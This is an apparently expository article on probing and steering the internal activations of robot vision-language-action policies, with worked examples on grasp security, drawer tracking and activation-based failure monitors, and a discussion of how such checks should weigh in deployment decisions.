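The tester may conclude that the activations contain some information about whether the hold is secure, beyond what the gripper's opening and the time since it closed provide. With 40 secure and 40 insecure frames, each from a different attempt, the 95% interval around 0.68 would run from about 0.56 to 0.80, which excludes the chance score of 0.5. But a probe that ranks a secure hold above a similar insecure one only 68% of the time is a poor safety check. Its score of 0.95 mostly reflects its ability to separate frames that the gripper's opening alone separates almost as well.

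The remaining signal might also come from a variable the tester didn't match on. If the robot loses its grip mostly on the blue mug, or if insecure holds occur mostly near the table, colour or height could produce an AUROC of 0.68. The tester can match on more variables, but each one makes suitable pairs harder to find.

The probe could also score above 0.68 with different training. When the tester trains it on all frames, it can remove most of the loss by using the opening, so it is less likely to learn subtler cues. Training it on separate matched frames removes that shortcut. The tester can also count how often the secure frame scores higher than its partner, because differences in opening between pairs can otherwise hide a real effect.

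### Moving the drawer without moving the arm

A simulator can produce matched cases directly. For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues trained linear probes on SmolVLA and OpenVLA, using images from ordinary attempts to open a drawer or turn a faucet. They then restored the simulator to each of four moments in an attempt, which fixed the arm's pose, and set the drawer to six positions from shut to 16 cm open, letting the scene settle each time. They did the same for the faucet, with angles up to 80 degrees. This gave 24 images for each of 12 new starting arrangements per task.

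If the probe tracks the drawer, its prediction should change when the drawer moves and stay the same when only the arm moves. The researchers measured the first property by the gain:

gain = (change in the prediction) / (change in the actual position),

calculated between the two ends of the range and averaged over the arm poses. A perfect probe has a gain of 1, and one that ignores the drawer has a gain of 0. For the second property, they measured how far the predictions for one drawer position spread across the four arm poses. A small spread is only good news if the gain is high, since a probe that always gives the same answer has no spread at all.

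| Task and policy | Error in ordinary attempts | Error when drawer or faucet and arm vary separately | Gain | Spread across arm poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 | 16.5 mm |
| Drawer, OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 | 9.8 mm |
| Faucet, SmolVLA | 4.4° | 38.4° | 0.02 | 7.4° |
| Faucet, OpenVLA | 3.3° | 37.1° | 0.05 | 5.8° |

When the drawer moved by 16 cm, the SmolVLA probe's prediction changed by only about 3 cm. Both probes did worse than always predicting 10 cm, which would have given an average error of about 51 mm on these drawer positions.

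The pattern persisted with nonlinear probes, with two other VLA models (π0 and GR00T N1.6) and with four general image networks. The image network results suggest that the problem isn't specific to robot policies. A probe given only the coordinates of a box around the drawer had a gain of about 1.07, so the images did contain the necessary information.

The main doubt about the experiment is that its images, which vary the drawer and the arm separately, are unusual. In training, the drawer was never wide open while the arm was still approaching it. The probes may have failed because the scenes were unfamiliar, even if they relied on the drawer in ordinary scenes. Kim and colleagues checked whether the drawer positions, the rendering or the choice of probe could explain the result, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out unfamiliar combinations of drawer and arm. Using matched frames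 from ordinary recordings avoids much of this problem.

The researchers also tried to predict a mug's position along one axis. The probe's gain was again low, at 0.14, but its error was already 128 mm in ordinary attempts, so there was no high score to explain. They then looked for mug scenes that were both physically valid and close to the training data. Of 64 candidates, 43 were physically valid and 5 were close enough to the training data, but none were both, so they reported no result. Others testing with a loose object may also find no scenes that meet both criteria.

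### Whether these measures predict failure

In a separate experiment, the team tested whether the probe's responses before an attempt predict the outcome, using a SmolVLA policy trained to open a drawer in LIBERO. They gave a simple failure predictor the probe's error on the first image and some physical measurements, such as the distance from the hand to the cabinet. They fitted the predictor on 96 starting arrangements and tested it on 128 others, with two attempts from each. The robot failed in 81 of the 256 test attempts.

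They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower scores are better, and always predicting the overall failure rate would score about 0.216.

| Information available to the predictor | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Initial error and physical measurements | 0.182 |
| The same, plus the error with drawer and arm varied separately | 0.176 |
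| The same, plus the gain error and the spread across arm poses | 0.171 |
| All of the above | 0.170 |

Adding the gain error (the gain's average distance from 1) and the spread lowered the score by 0.010. This is a small improvement, but its 95% interval, 0.002 to 0.018, excludes zero. The data don't show that these two measures are better than the plain error on the same images, because the interval for that difference includes zero.

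Ordinary accuracy was also higher when attempts succeeded. The probe's average error over an attempt was 6.7 mm for starting arrangements where both attempts succeeded and 55.1 mm where both failed. But this error isn't available until the attempt is over, and a lower error doesn't always mean more successes. When the researchers changed the arm's starting pose, the error fell from 38.8 to 30.7 mm, but successes also fell, from 106 to 52 out of 128.

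An earlier pilot of 20 attempts included seven failures. The drawer was still shut at the end of each, yet the probe's last prediction was that it was open by 97 to 125 mm. One would expect this error from a probe that relies on elapsed time or the arm's movement. A mug probe with the same fault would predict a secure hold near the end of an attempt in which the robot never picked the mug up.

A policy can perform well even when the probe does poorly. On a stove task, the probe's gain was close to zero, but the policy succeeded in 60 of 64 attempts.

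### Contact out of schedule, and a stopped arm

The MolmoBot study tested contact with the object, a concept closer to a secure hold. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that 91.3% accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe tracks contact, because contact co-occurs with other variables in ordinary attempts.

The researchers tested the probe on contact that began or ended at unusual times. They stopped the arm in 123 episodes and moved the object in 1 cm steps, either towards an open gripper until the two touched or away from the gripper until contact broke. The probe had been trained only on ordinary frames from other houses, but it still decoded contact well above chance. Since the arm was still, neither its pose nor the usual timing of contact could explain the change in the probe's output.

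The researchers also repeated the early touches with the gripper forced shut. If the probe had relied on the gripper's closure, it should have detected contact before the object arrived, but detection didn't get worse. The opposite test, in which contact broke while the gripper was forced open, included only 24 poses because opening the gripper usually released the object. The probe gave contact the higher score in 75% of them.

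This is good evidence that MolmoBot's activations encode contact, but not that they encode a secure hold. A tester could adapt the method by keeping the arm still and shifting the mug between the fingers, so that the fingers hold it near its middle in one frame and by the edge in another. The tester would then use a push test to label each frame.

Task phase also gave a high score. In MolmoBot's action expert, a linear classifier distinguished reaching, grasping, transporting and placing with 92% balanced accuracy in houses absent from its training data (chance was 25%). The researchers then simulated a frozen arm by giving the policy the current image twice, instead of the current image and an earlier one. The predicted phase shifted towards grasping, which shows that the policy infers the phase partly from motion.

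Closing commands to the gripper rose during reaching. The share of steps that commanded a closed gripper fell by 68 percentage points during placing and didn't change during transport. Motion can't be the only cue, since the classifier still identified most of the frozen placing moments correctly.

Holding out whole houses couldn't expose the probe's dependence on motion, because motion and phase are correlated in every house. A matched test set for secure holds should therefore include attempts in which the arm pauses, both with and without a secure hold.

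### Interpreting a low score

If a probe scores close to chance, the policy may not represent the concept, but there are several other possibilities.

| Possible cause | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Retrain and test with reference labels | The score rises |
| Unsuitable training examples | Train on more attempts or on matched frames | The score rises |
| Wrong layer or position | Probe other layers, positions and parts of the model | The score is high elsewhere |
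| A nonlinear code | Train a small nonlinear probe and give it a control task | It does better on the real labels but not on the control |
| The inputs lack the information | Train a separate network on the policy's images and joint readings | That network fails too |
| The policy doesn't represent the concept | All of the tests above | The separate network succeeds but no probe does |

Label errors are the easiest cause to check. If the matched frames had caption labels with random errors at the rates found in the earlier audit (15% and 25%), a measured AUROC of 0.68 would correspond to a true value of 0.80. The push-test labels in the mug example rule out this problem for the test frames, but the probe could still have learned the wrong thing from incorrect captions in the training set.

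In the drawer experiment, the probe's error depended heavily on its training images. Kim and colleagues replaced 36 ordinary training images with 36 that showed the same drawer positions but varied the drawer and the arm separately. For SmolVLA, this reduced the error on separately varied images from 52.6 to 26.5 mm, so the activations contained more information about the drawer than the original probe had used. However, the error on ordinary images rose from 37.4 to 53.1 mm.

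The score also depends on where in the model the activations are taken from. When the team averaged only the activations at the drawer's image patches, the gain for SmolVLA rose from 0.20 to 0.52. In MolmoBot, a probe for the target object's position within a scene failed on the instruction's tokens before layer 12 but worked best on them at layers 18 to 21. The image patches contained little of this information at any layer. The wrist's orientation had an R² of 0.31 in the backbone and 0.87 in the action expert, so a tester who probed only the backbone could have concluded that the policy barely represents it.

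A concept can also lack a single direction that works over its whole range. MolmoBot encodes the distance to an object along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances below about 15 cm and one for longer distances. Separate probes reached an R² of 0.70 for the shorter distances and 0.81 for the longer ones, but each stopped responding outside its range. It is useful to try fitting probes to parts of the range before using a nonlinear probe, because a nonlinear probe could compute the concept itself.

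The separate network distinguishes a policy that does not use available information from one that never receives it. In the second case, a new sensor might help, but more training on the same images would not.

Failed probes can't prove that a concept is absent, because the policy might encode it in a form nobody has tried. The tester can still report how strong a signal the search could have missed. Suppose the best probe, chosen on separate validation attempts, gets an AUROC of 0.52 on the 80 matched frames, with an interval from about 0.39 to 0.65. If a probe for contact, trained with the same number of labels, gets 0.95, the procedure evidently works for a related concept. The tester could then report that these probes probably can't detect secure holds with an AUROC above 0.65.

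## Testing whether the policy acts on the concept

If the mug probe scores well even on matched frames, the activations contain information about whether the hold is secure, but that information may not affect the policy's movements. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (g, s), where g tracks how far the gripper has closed and s tracks whether the hold is secure. The next layer sets the arm's upward speed to 2g. A probe with weights (0, 1) perfectly decodes whether the hold is secure, but changing s has no effect on the speed.

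Real networks can hold a lot of information they don't use. An activation of 4,096 numbers can carry far more than an action of seven numbers requires, and the backbone learned to describe images before it learned to move a robot. To find out whether the policy uses a concept, a tester has to change the concept's internal representation and check whether the action changes as predicted.

The tester should write down the prediction before making the edit. Almost any edit slightly changes some of the action's numbers, and it is easy to explain a change after seeing it.

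### Adding a direction

The simplest edit moves the activation along the concept's direction:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the probe's weight vector rescaled to length 1, and α sets the size and sign of the move. The tester makes this change at one layer, lets the later layers run as usual and compares the resulting action with the original. The tester can use recorded frames to choose α. If v · h averages 6 for secure holds and 2 for insecure ones, α = −4 turns a typical secure value into a typical insecure one. For the mug, this edit should slow or stop the lift.

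Another candidate for v is the difference between the average activations of secure and insecure frames from matched pairs. The probe's weights give the direction that best separates the two groups, which can differ from the direction in which the activations change between them.

Any disturbance of this size might disrupt the policy, so the tester repeats the edit with random directions u of length 1 and the same α. If the concept's direction were no different from 19 random ones, it would have the largest effect only one time in 20. But random directions can be too weak a comparison. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, with a typical cosine of about 0.016, so the later layers may hardly respond to it. Jeong and colleagues confined their edits to the 32 directions along which the activations varied most. Another useful control is the direction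 of a confound, such as the gripper's opening.

The two directions may also overlap. If g is now the direction for the gripper's opening, with length 1, and v · g = 0.5, then subtracting 4v also lowers the value along g by 2. Subtracting a multiple of v − (v · g)g, rescaled to length 1, instead leaves the value along g unchanged.

### Removing a direction

To remove a concept, the tester gives every frame the same value along v:

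h′ = h − (v · h − m)v,

where m is the average of v · h over the recording. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), h = (4, 3) and m = 3, v · h is 4.8, so the edit subtracts 1.8v and gives (2.92, 1.56). Setting the value to zero would also remove the information, but zero may lie far outside the normal range.

The policy should then stop distinguishing secure holds from insecure ones. If it normally lifts at 10 cm/s with a secure hold and 4 cm/s with an insecure one, the two speeds should move closer together.

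The control moves each frame's activation the same distance along a random direction u, h′ = h − (v · h − m)u. Removing a random direction instead would be too mild a control, because an activation usually has only a small component along that direction.

If the speeds still differ, the policy may be using information that the edit missed. The tester can train a new probe on the edited activations to see whether the concept can still be decoded from other directions. Later layers may also recover the concept from positions that the tester did not edit.

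### Swapping activations between episodes

A swap doesn't require a concept direction. The tester runs the policy on a frame x with a secure hold and replaces the activations at one layer with those from a frame d of another episode, where the hold is insecure. Matched frames are suitable pairs. Liao and Cao measure the effect as

C = ‖a(x ← d) − a(x)‖ − ‖a(x ← x) − a(x)‖,

where a(x) is the normal action and a(x ← d) is the action after the swap. The second term corrects for noise. Replacing a frame's activations with its own should change nothing, but Octo-Small's action still shifted by about 0.15, because its action head starts from random noise.

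C measures the size of a change but not its direction, so testing the prediction also requires measuring how far the swap moves the arm's speed from its value in x towards its value in d. If the arm rises at 10 cm/s in x, 4 cm/s in d and 5.5 cm/s after the swap, the speed has moved (10 − 5.5)/(10 − 4) = 75% of the way.

One control adds a random vector with the same norm as the difference between the two activations. Another swaps in activations from a different episode where the hold is also secure. That swap may change the mug's colour and the lighting but not the concept, so it should affect the lift much less than a swap that changes the concept.

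The advantage of a swap is that the policy really produced the inserted values. The disadvantage is that it transfers everything else that differs between the frames. A narrower version transfers only the value along v:

h′ = h + (v · h_d − v · h)v,

where h_d is the donor's activation. The choice of layer matters too. In the last layers of an action expert, a full swap can simply transfer the donor's nearly finished movement.

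### Values the policy never produces

A large enough change to the policy's activations, in almost any direction, will alter what the robot does. A robot that freezes because its activations are abnormal looks much like one that pauses because its grip is loose.

The tester can reduce this risk by keeping v · h within the range seen in the recording and by trying several sizes of edit. An effect that appears with small edits and grows steadily with their size is more credible than one that appears only with the largest edits. Probes for other facts, such as the position of the hand, should have about the same outputs before and after the edit.

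These checks can't rule out unfamiliar combinations of activations. The activations for "not held securely" and "the fingers are closed around a mug that isn't moving" may each be normal, but the policy may never have produced them together. The drawer experiment had the same weakness. Swaps between matched frames are less likely to create such combinations, because both holds occurred with the same gripper opening.

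### One action or a whole episode

In a next-action test, the tester runs a saved frame through the policy with and without the edit and compares the two actions. The robot doesn't move, so the test is easy to run and repeat, and the tester can use thousands of frames.

In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out the changed action, which changes the next camera image and therefore the next activation. Small effects can add up. For example, an extra millimetre per step becomes 5 cm after 50 steps. They can also disappear if the policy corrects the deviation.

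Closed-loop results are harder to attribute to the concept. If lowering "held securely" makes the arm stop for a moment, the policy then receives images of a motionless arm. MolmoBot closed its gripper more often when given such images during reaching, so a later gripper movement could be a response to the pause. Testers need both tests because the next-action test isolates the immediate effect of the edit, while the closed-loop test shows whether that effect matters for the task.

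If a policy computes many movements at once, the edit takes effect only when it computes its next sequence.

### Lowering "held securely" in the mug example

A hypothetical closed-loop test uses 40 simulated lifts in which the hold passes the push test. For each lift, the simulator returns to the moment when the mug is 5 cm above the table, and the policy continues from there for two seconds under each of four conditions. The tester predicts in writing that lowering "held securely" will make the robot pause or grasp again.

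| Edit | Pauses or new grasps |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 |
| "Held securely" lowered | 24 of 40 |
| Same-size move along a random direction (average of 19) | 2 of 40 |
| Same-size move along the gripper-opening direction | 6 of 40 |

This result would be good evidence that the policy uses the concept. New grasps would be stronger evidence than pauses, because a policy disrupted by the edit might also stop. As a check in the opposite direction, raising "held securely" when the hold is loose should make the robot lift when it would otherwise have hesitated.

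If the robot had kept lifting in all four conditions, the result would be ambiguous. Many demonstration sets contain only smooth, successful grasps. A policy trained on them has no examples of how to respond to a loose hold, so it may represent the looseness without having learned to act on it. The tester can check whether it has learned a response by giving the unedited policy a hold that really is loose.

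| Response to a really loose hold | Response to the lowered representation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses or grasps again | Pauses or grasps again | The policy uses the representation |
| Pauses or grasps again | Keeps lifting | The policy relies on other information, or the edit missed part of the representation |
| Keeps lifting | Keeps lifting | Ambiguous: the policy may never have learned a response |
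| Keeps lifting | Pauses or grasps again | The edit probably disrupted something else |

When the demonstrations contain no regrasping, the tester should look for a behaviour they do contain, such as the start of the lift. Every successful demonstration includes this, normally after the fingers have gripped the mug. If the policy acts on "held securely", lowering it just before the lift starts should delay the lift, and raising it slightly early should bring the lift forward. But if the demonstrators always lifted half a second after closing the gripper, the policy may have learned that delay instead, in which case neither edit would have any effect.

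### Steering speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, edited a policy without any labelled frames. Their method, which Buurmeijer and colleagues later used as a baseline, relies on the feedforward block in each backbone layer. The block's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ.

The value vectors wᵢ are fixed, while their weights fᵢ(x) depend on the input. Each value vector makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely, so the team could pick out vectors associated with words such as "slow" or "high". To steer the policy, they set the weights of a chosen group of these vectors to a constant.

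The simulation experiment steered OpenVLA on ten long tasks, with ten runs each. On average, groups of "fast" vectors made the hand move 27.73% further than "slow" groups. The difference varied greatly between settings, and the lowest reported effect size was slightly negative, so the effect may have been reversed in at least one setting. This comparison doesn't show how either group differs from random vectors.

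They included that control in their experiments with π0-FAST on a real arm. The robot put a toy penguin in a basket in one task and a toy seal on a plate in the other. They set the weights of six value vectors to 10 and ran each condition ten times. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest steps. The "high" and "fast" vectors gave results close to those of the unedited policy, as did six randomly chosen vectors. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

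Only the height experiment was closed-loop. In the speed experiment, the team computed the steered actions at every timestep but always executed the unsteered one. The speed experiment therefore shows that the policy proposed smaller steps when steered, but not that the robot would have finished the task at a slower pace.

Häon and colleagues deliberately recorded the penguin task at three heights and the seal task at three speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. The policy had therefore learned both low and high paths, and steering could select between them. A mug policy trained on only one grasp has no such alternative. Steering with "high" and "fast" failed, however, so an edit can have no effect even when the demonstrations contain the behaviour. The team suggests that the policy may already have treated its normal path as high and fast.

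The constant of 10 does not depend on how active the vectors normally are, so it could push activations outside their usual range. The random group makes general disruption a less likely explanation, but one group of six is a small sample of possible random edits.

### Instructions that the policy encodes but doesn't follow

Changing the input is another way to test whether a policy acts on information. Jiang and colleagues named a different object in the instruction without changing the scene. They tested two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two policies that also learn to predict future images, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The table shows how often the robot completed the task with each object.

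| Setting and policy | Newly named object | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object, π0.5 | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| LIBERO-Object, GR00T N1.7 | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object, FastWAM | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object, LingBot-VA | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot, π0.5 | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot, GR00T N1.7 | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The near-perfect probes for the new object are therefore almost useless for predicting which object the robot will pick up. The policies do act on language in other situations. On LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks differ in their goals, replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut success from at least 97% to between 4% and 12% in all four policies. They seem to follow the instruction mainly when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

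The team also estimated how much the instruction contributes to the action through the network's attention, the mechanism that mixes information between positions. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO and about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Yet giving π0.5 a random sentence as its instruction lowered its success in RoboTwin's standard setting from 72.8% to 48.9%. The instruction can evidently have a large effect on behaviour even when its share of attention is small, so measuring that share is a poor substitute for changing the instruction and testing how the policy responds.

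Jiang and colleagues didn't edit any activations, and they say their internal measurements don't establish a cause. The experiment shows that the new name doesn't control which object the policy chooses, but it doesn't show where in the network the name loses its influence. Swapping activations at the object's name and at its image patches, one layer at a time, might locate that point.

### Visual history that duplicates the present

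Liao and Cao edited activations, using 250 pairs of consecutive images from BridgeData V2. On Octo-Small, a linear probe predicted the previous image's content with an R² of up to 0.398. When they subtracted what the current image explained and predicted only the remainder, the best R² fell to 0.019. It was 0.015 for the larger Octo-Base and −0.011 for CronusVLA, a policy with a different design.

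The swaps replaced Octo-Small's activations for the previous image with those from another episode. The table shows C, the noise-corrected change in the action, with the current image intact and with it blacked out.

| Layer | Current image intact | Current image black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.481 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.361 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
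| 8 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

The differences are statistically significant at layers 0, 2 and 4, but not from layer 6 onwards. Less severe damage to the current image, such as blur or partial covering, produced no significant difference at layer 4. When the researchers instead blocked the policy's attention to the previous image, the difference again dropped sharply between layers 4 and 6, from 0.137 to 0.045.

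Liao and Cao's data show that losing the current image increases the policy's reliance on the past, and that this increase comes from the early layers. The data do not support their stronger conclusion that the policy uses history only as a fallback. With the current image intact, a swap at layer 0 still changed the action by 0.356, so the previous image had some influence under normal conditions too. The decline with depth is also partly inevitable, since a swap can affect the action only through later layers.

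In CronusVLA, by contrast, reliance on history fell from 0.050 to 0.036 when the current image went black. Inserting another episode's history moved its action towards that episode's action by 0.167 more than a random insertion did. In Octo-Small, such insertions had only a modest effect, and restoring the clean history didn't measurably repair the action after a blackout. Two policies can therefore encode the same information but use it differently, so a tester can't assume that a result about how one policy uses information holds for another.

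All of these tests looked only at the next action, so they don't show how the differences would affect a complete task. Neither this study nor the one by Jiang and colleagues tests grasp stability. The two studies make it plausible that a policy could encode whether a hold is secure without acting on that information, but a tester would still have to check the particular policy.

### A quantity that changes as the robot acts

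According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, which can be used both to read the concept and to steer the network. Researchers developed the idea mainly for language models, where a concept such as the language of a text stays fixed while the model processes it. In manipulation, the robot's own actions change the value of a concept such as a mug's height.

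Jeong and colleagues therefore define a probe for the height after a sequence of movements:

future height = λ(x) · γ(u),

where λ(x) is the activation in state x and γ(u) is a weight vector that depends on the movements u. An ordinary probe uses the same weights whatever the robot does next.

They prove that some representation makes this formula as accurate as one likes if the physics is smooth, the commands are bounded and the time span is short enough. This doesn't mean that a trained policy has such a representation. The smoothness condition also fits grasping poorly, because forces can change abruptly when a finger touches or loses contact with the mug.

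A further result concerns steering. It assumes that the formula is exact and that the policy chooses movements at random, with probabilities that depend on the activation in a particular exponential form. Adding α times the right direction then multiplies the probability of each movement by exp(α × future height) and rescales the total to 1. Suppose two movements are equally likely and raise the mug by 0 and 2 cm, so the average is 1 cm. With α = 1, their weights become 1 and 7.39, and the average rises to 1.76 cm. In general,

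d(average height)/dα = variance of the height ≥ 0,

so a larger α can never lower the average.

The pretrained model they tested, OpenVLA-OFT, doesn't meet these assumptions. Its action head, the network that turns activations into movements, always gives the same movements for the same activation and doesn't have the assumed exponential form. The team therefore adapted the method by combining the probe's prediction of how movements affect the mug with a calculation of how activations affect the movements. This gave the direction in which the predicted height rises fastest.

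They tested seven quantities, each in 20 simulated states, and changed the activation by at most 4% of its length. The quantity rose steadily with α in 138 of the 140 states. The table shows the median difference in millimetres between the strongest positive and negative edits, after one sequence of eight movements. For the two distances, a positive number means the mug ended up closer to its plate.

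| Quantity | Adapted direction | Ordinary probe direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Height of the yellow-and-white mug | +11.2 | −2.1 | −1.0 |
| White mug's distance to its plate | +11.9 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Yellow-and-white mug's distance to its plate | +12.2 | +3.5 | −0.2 |

A direction that decodes a concept very accurately can still fail to steer the policy, or steer it the wrong way. The ordinary probe predicted the white mug's current height very accurately, but pushing the activation towards "higher" lowered the mug slightly. MIND's feature for movement along +x also had a reversed effect on π0.5.

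The success of the adapted direction is less surprising. The team edited the activations just before the action head, where they largely determine the movement, and chose states in which different movements clearly changed the outcome. If the hand is holding a mug, any edit that raises the hand also raises the mug. The experiment shows that one can find such edits without a simulator, but it doesn't show that the policy normally uses the mug's height to choose its actions.

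In a closed-loop demonstration, the team repeated the edit at six successive decisions, over 2.4 seconds. The hand ended 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 9 cm when they steered towards it and 20 cm when they steered in the opposite direction. Steering towards the other mug reduced the hand's distance to that mug from 26.9 to 24.1 cm, but the robot still headed for the white one.

For the mug example, these results mean that a failed edit along the probe's direction is weak evidence that the policy ignores "held securely". Before concluding that it does, the tester should also try an edit along the difference between matched frames, as well as a swap, which doesn't depend on having found the right direction.

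## Using the result in a deployment decision

Physical trials provide the main evidence for deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to deploy, and a good result from a concept check doesn't justify running fewer of them. The check is mainly useful for choosing which conditions the trials should cover. It can also help a team compare versions of a policy, and the same probe can monitor the robot while it works.

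### What the check adds to physical trials

A matched test can reveal a shortcut that ordinary trials miss. If the mug probe does well only when the answer can be inferred from the gripper's opening, the policy may rely on the opening too, and the tester should try mugs for which the opening is misleading. *Embodied Interpretability* offers another way to look for shortcuts. Its method masks regions of the camera image, estimates how much each one influences the action, and calculates how much of that influence comes from features irrelevant to the task. The method doesn't require labels for secure holds, but a single region can show several facts. The patch where the fingers touch the mug, for example, shows both how far they have closed and whether the mug has begun to slip.

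Knowing about a shortcut also helps testers find failures in fewer trials. In a hypothetical case, one mug in ten is wet, and the robot drops 30% of wet mugs but no dry ones. Its overall drop rate is 3%, so 60 trials with randomly chosen mugs have a 16% chance of including no drops. If the probe does badly on wet mugs, the tester can run 20 trials with only wet mugs, and the chance of seeing no drops is below 0.1%.

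Comparing two versions of a policy by trials alone is slow. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, and that still leaves a 20% chance of missing the difference. A tester can run a concept check on both versions using the same labelled frames, without moving the robot. If the matched AUROC drops from 0.85 to 0.65 after an update, the team has a reason to test grasping again before release. A rise from 0.65 to 0.85 is weaker evidence of improvement, since the new version may not use the extra information.

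### Whether it should count as evidence

The main reason to count a concept check as evidence is that trials cover only the conditions testers thought to include. The number of successful trials indicates little about how the policy will handle an unfamiliar mug. If the tester can show that the policy detects a loose hold and responds by grasping again, there is some reason to expect it to do the same with new mugs.

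The tester has to repeat the check on unfamiliar mugs to confirm this, since probes can fail when the tasks change, as Dalal and colleagues' probes did. The check can still be worthwhile, because running thousands of saved frames through a policy takes much less effort than performing hundreds of real lifts.

The main objection to a concept check is that a policy can encode a concept and ignore it, or perform well without it. In experiments from *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, internal representations distinguished prompts with 99.3% accuracy, but success with an empty prompt didn't differ significantly from success with the correct one. The stove policy that Kim and colleagues tested usually succeeded, although their probe did poorly. A team relying on a concept check could therefore approve a bad policy or reject a good one. The check also takes engineering time that the team could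 spend on trials.

An intervention answers part of this objection. But a policy can also act on a wrong value, so the objection seems decisive against treating a good result as permission to deploy. It is weaker against treating a bad result as a warning, because a false warning leads to some extra trials, while false reassurance can lead to broken mugs or injuries. It is therefore sensible to add trials or narrow the permitted use after a bad result, but never to remove trials because of a good one.

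### Predicting failure from activations

Several teams have trained monitors that use a policy's activations to predict whether an attempt will fail. Many of these monitors do clearly better than chance, but their alarms are often wrong or late.

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained small networks as failure monitors on the last-layer activations of OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. Each training episode had a single label, success or failure, and the tests included tasks absent from the training data. Averaged over four simulated settings, the simpler of the two monitors had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unfamiliar ones, where the best comparison method reached 0.74.

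These scores don't show that the alarms came in time. Gu and colleagues scored each episode by the monitor's highest value at any point, so an alarm after the failure counted as much as one before it. They report that alarms can come early, potentially before the failure, but in one real-robot example the alarm came after the object had slipped out of the gripper. The simpler monitor adds up its output over the episode, so its score can only rise. If failed episodes ran to the time limit and successful ones ended early, part of the AUROC could reflect episode length.

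Training on one label per episode may also make the signal harder to find. Park, Li and colleagues argue in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that copying the label to every time step obscures the moments when a failure shows.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured whether alarms came early enough to be useful. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten simulated tasks. To find when failure became unavoidable, they restored saved states and let the policy continue several times from each. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the estimated chance of recovery stays at or below 10%. The table shows how their monitor, which uses sparse autoencoder features, performed on held-out attempts.

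| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning time for those alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

A team that accepted false alarms in only 14% of successful attempts would get a useful warning for a third of the failures. The monitor may also succeed partly by recognizing the task, because OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task and 12% at another. Rogers and colleagues took the activations from layer 0, at the start of the backbone, so they probably reflect the camera image more than anything the policy has computed from it.

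Mahato and Ren's study has the largest gap between how well a probe ranks steps and how usable it is as an alarm. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 but an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of only 0.352. AUPRC averages precision over the possible thresholds, where precision is the share of flagged steps that come shortly before a failure. When such steps are rare, AUPRC can be low despite a high AUROC, because even a small rate of false alarms produces many false alarms relative to correct ones.

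The researchers set the alarm threshold using episodes with undisturbed camera images. In those same episodes, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 alarms per episode, although it was active for only 2.63% of steps. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since OpenVLA also failed in many undisturbed episodes. Still, an operator would probably start to ignore a monitor that averaged three interruptions per attempt.

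Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained their monitor only on the part of each failed attempt before the failure. They wanted it to learn what precedes a failure, which may differ from what a failed attempt looks like. They counted a detection only if it came at or before the failure, and averaged the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms at the start of each attempt would score 20% on this measure. On unfamiliar tasks, the monitor scored 39% to 48% in simulation and 26% on a real robot. MIND's monitor also did much better in most simulations than on a real robot. The vision-language model Gemini supplied the failure times, so its labelling errors affect these figures.

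In a study for an ICML 2026 workshop, Yang and Mokalla compared several internal signals in π0.5 and found that the confidence of probes for movement direction predicted failure best. Probes for the gripper's state were weaker predictors, but the comparison covers failures in general, so the gripper's state might still be the better signal for slips.

### Why a failure alarm doesn't verify a secure hold

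Attempts fail for many reasons, so a monitor can predict failure without detecting a given cause. Suppose 100 attempts with the mug fail, 20 because the mug slips and 80 because the arm gets stuck. A monitor that detects only a stuck arm would catch 80% of the failures but miss every slip.

The training labels often don't mention a concept. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels a moment as a failure when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress towards its goal. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure and raises an alarm based on how far the activations are from those in the training data and whether successive movement plans disagree. An unfamiliar mug could trigger the alarm even if the robot held it firmly.

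Podolinsky and colleagues come closer to identifying a cause, because their monitor also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp. But on unfamiliar real-robot tasks, its top prediction was only 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than always predicting the most common kind. Even a correct prediction wouldn't show that the policy represents the difference between a secure hold and a loose one.

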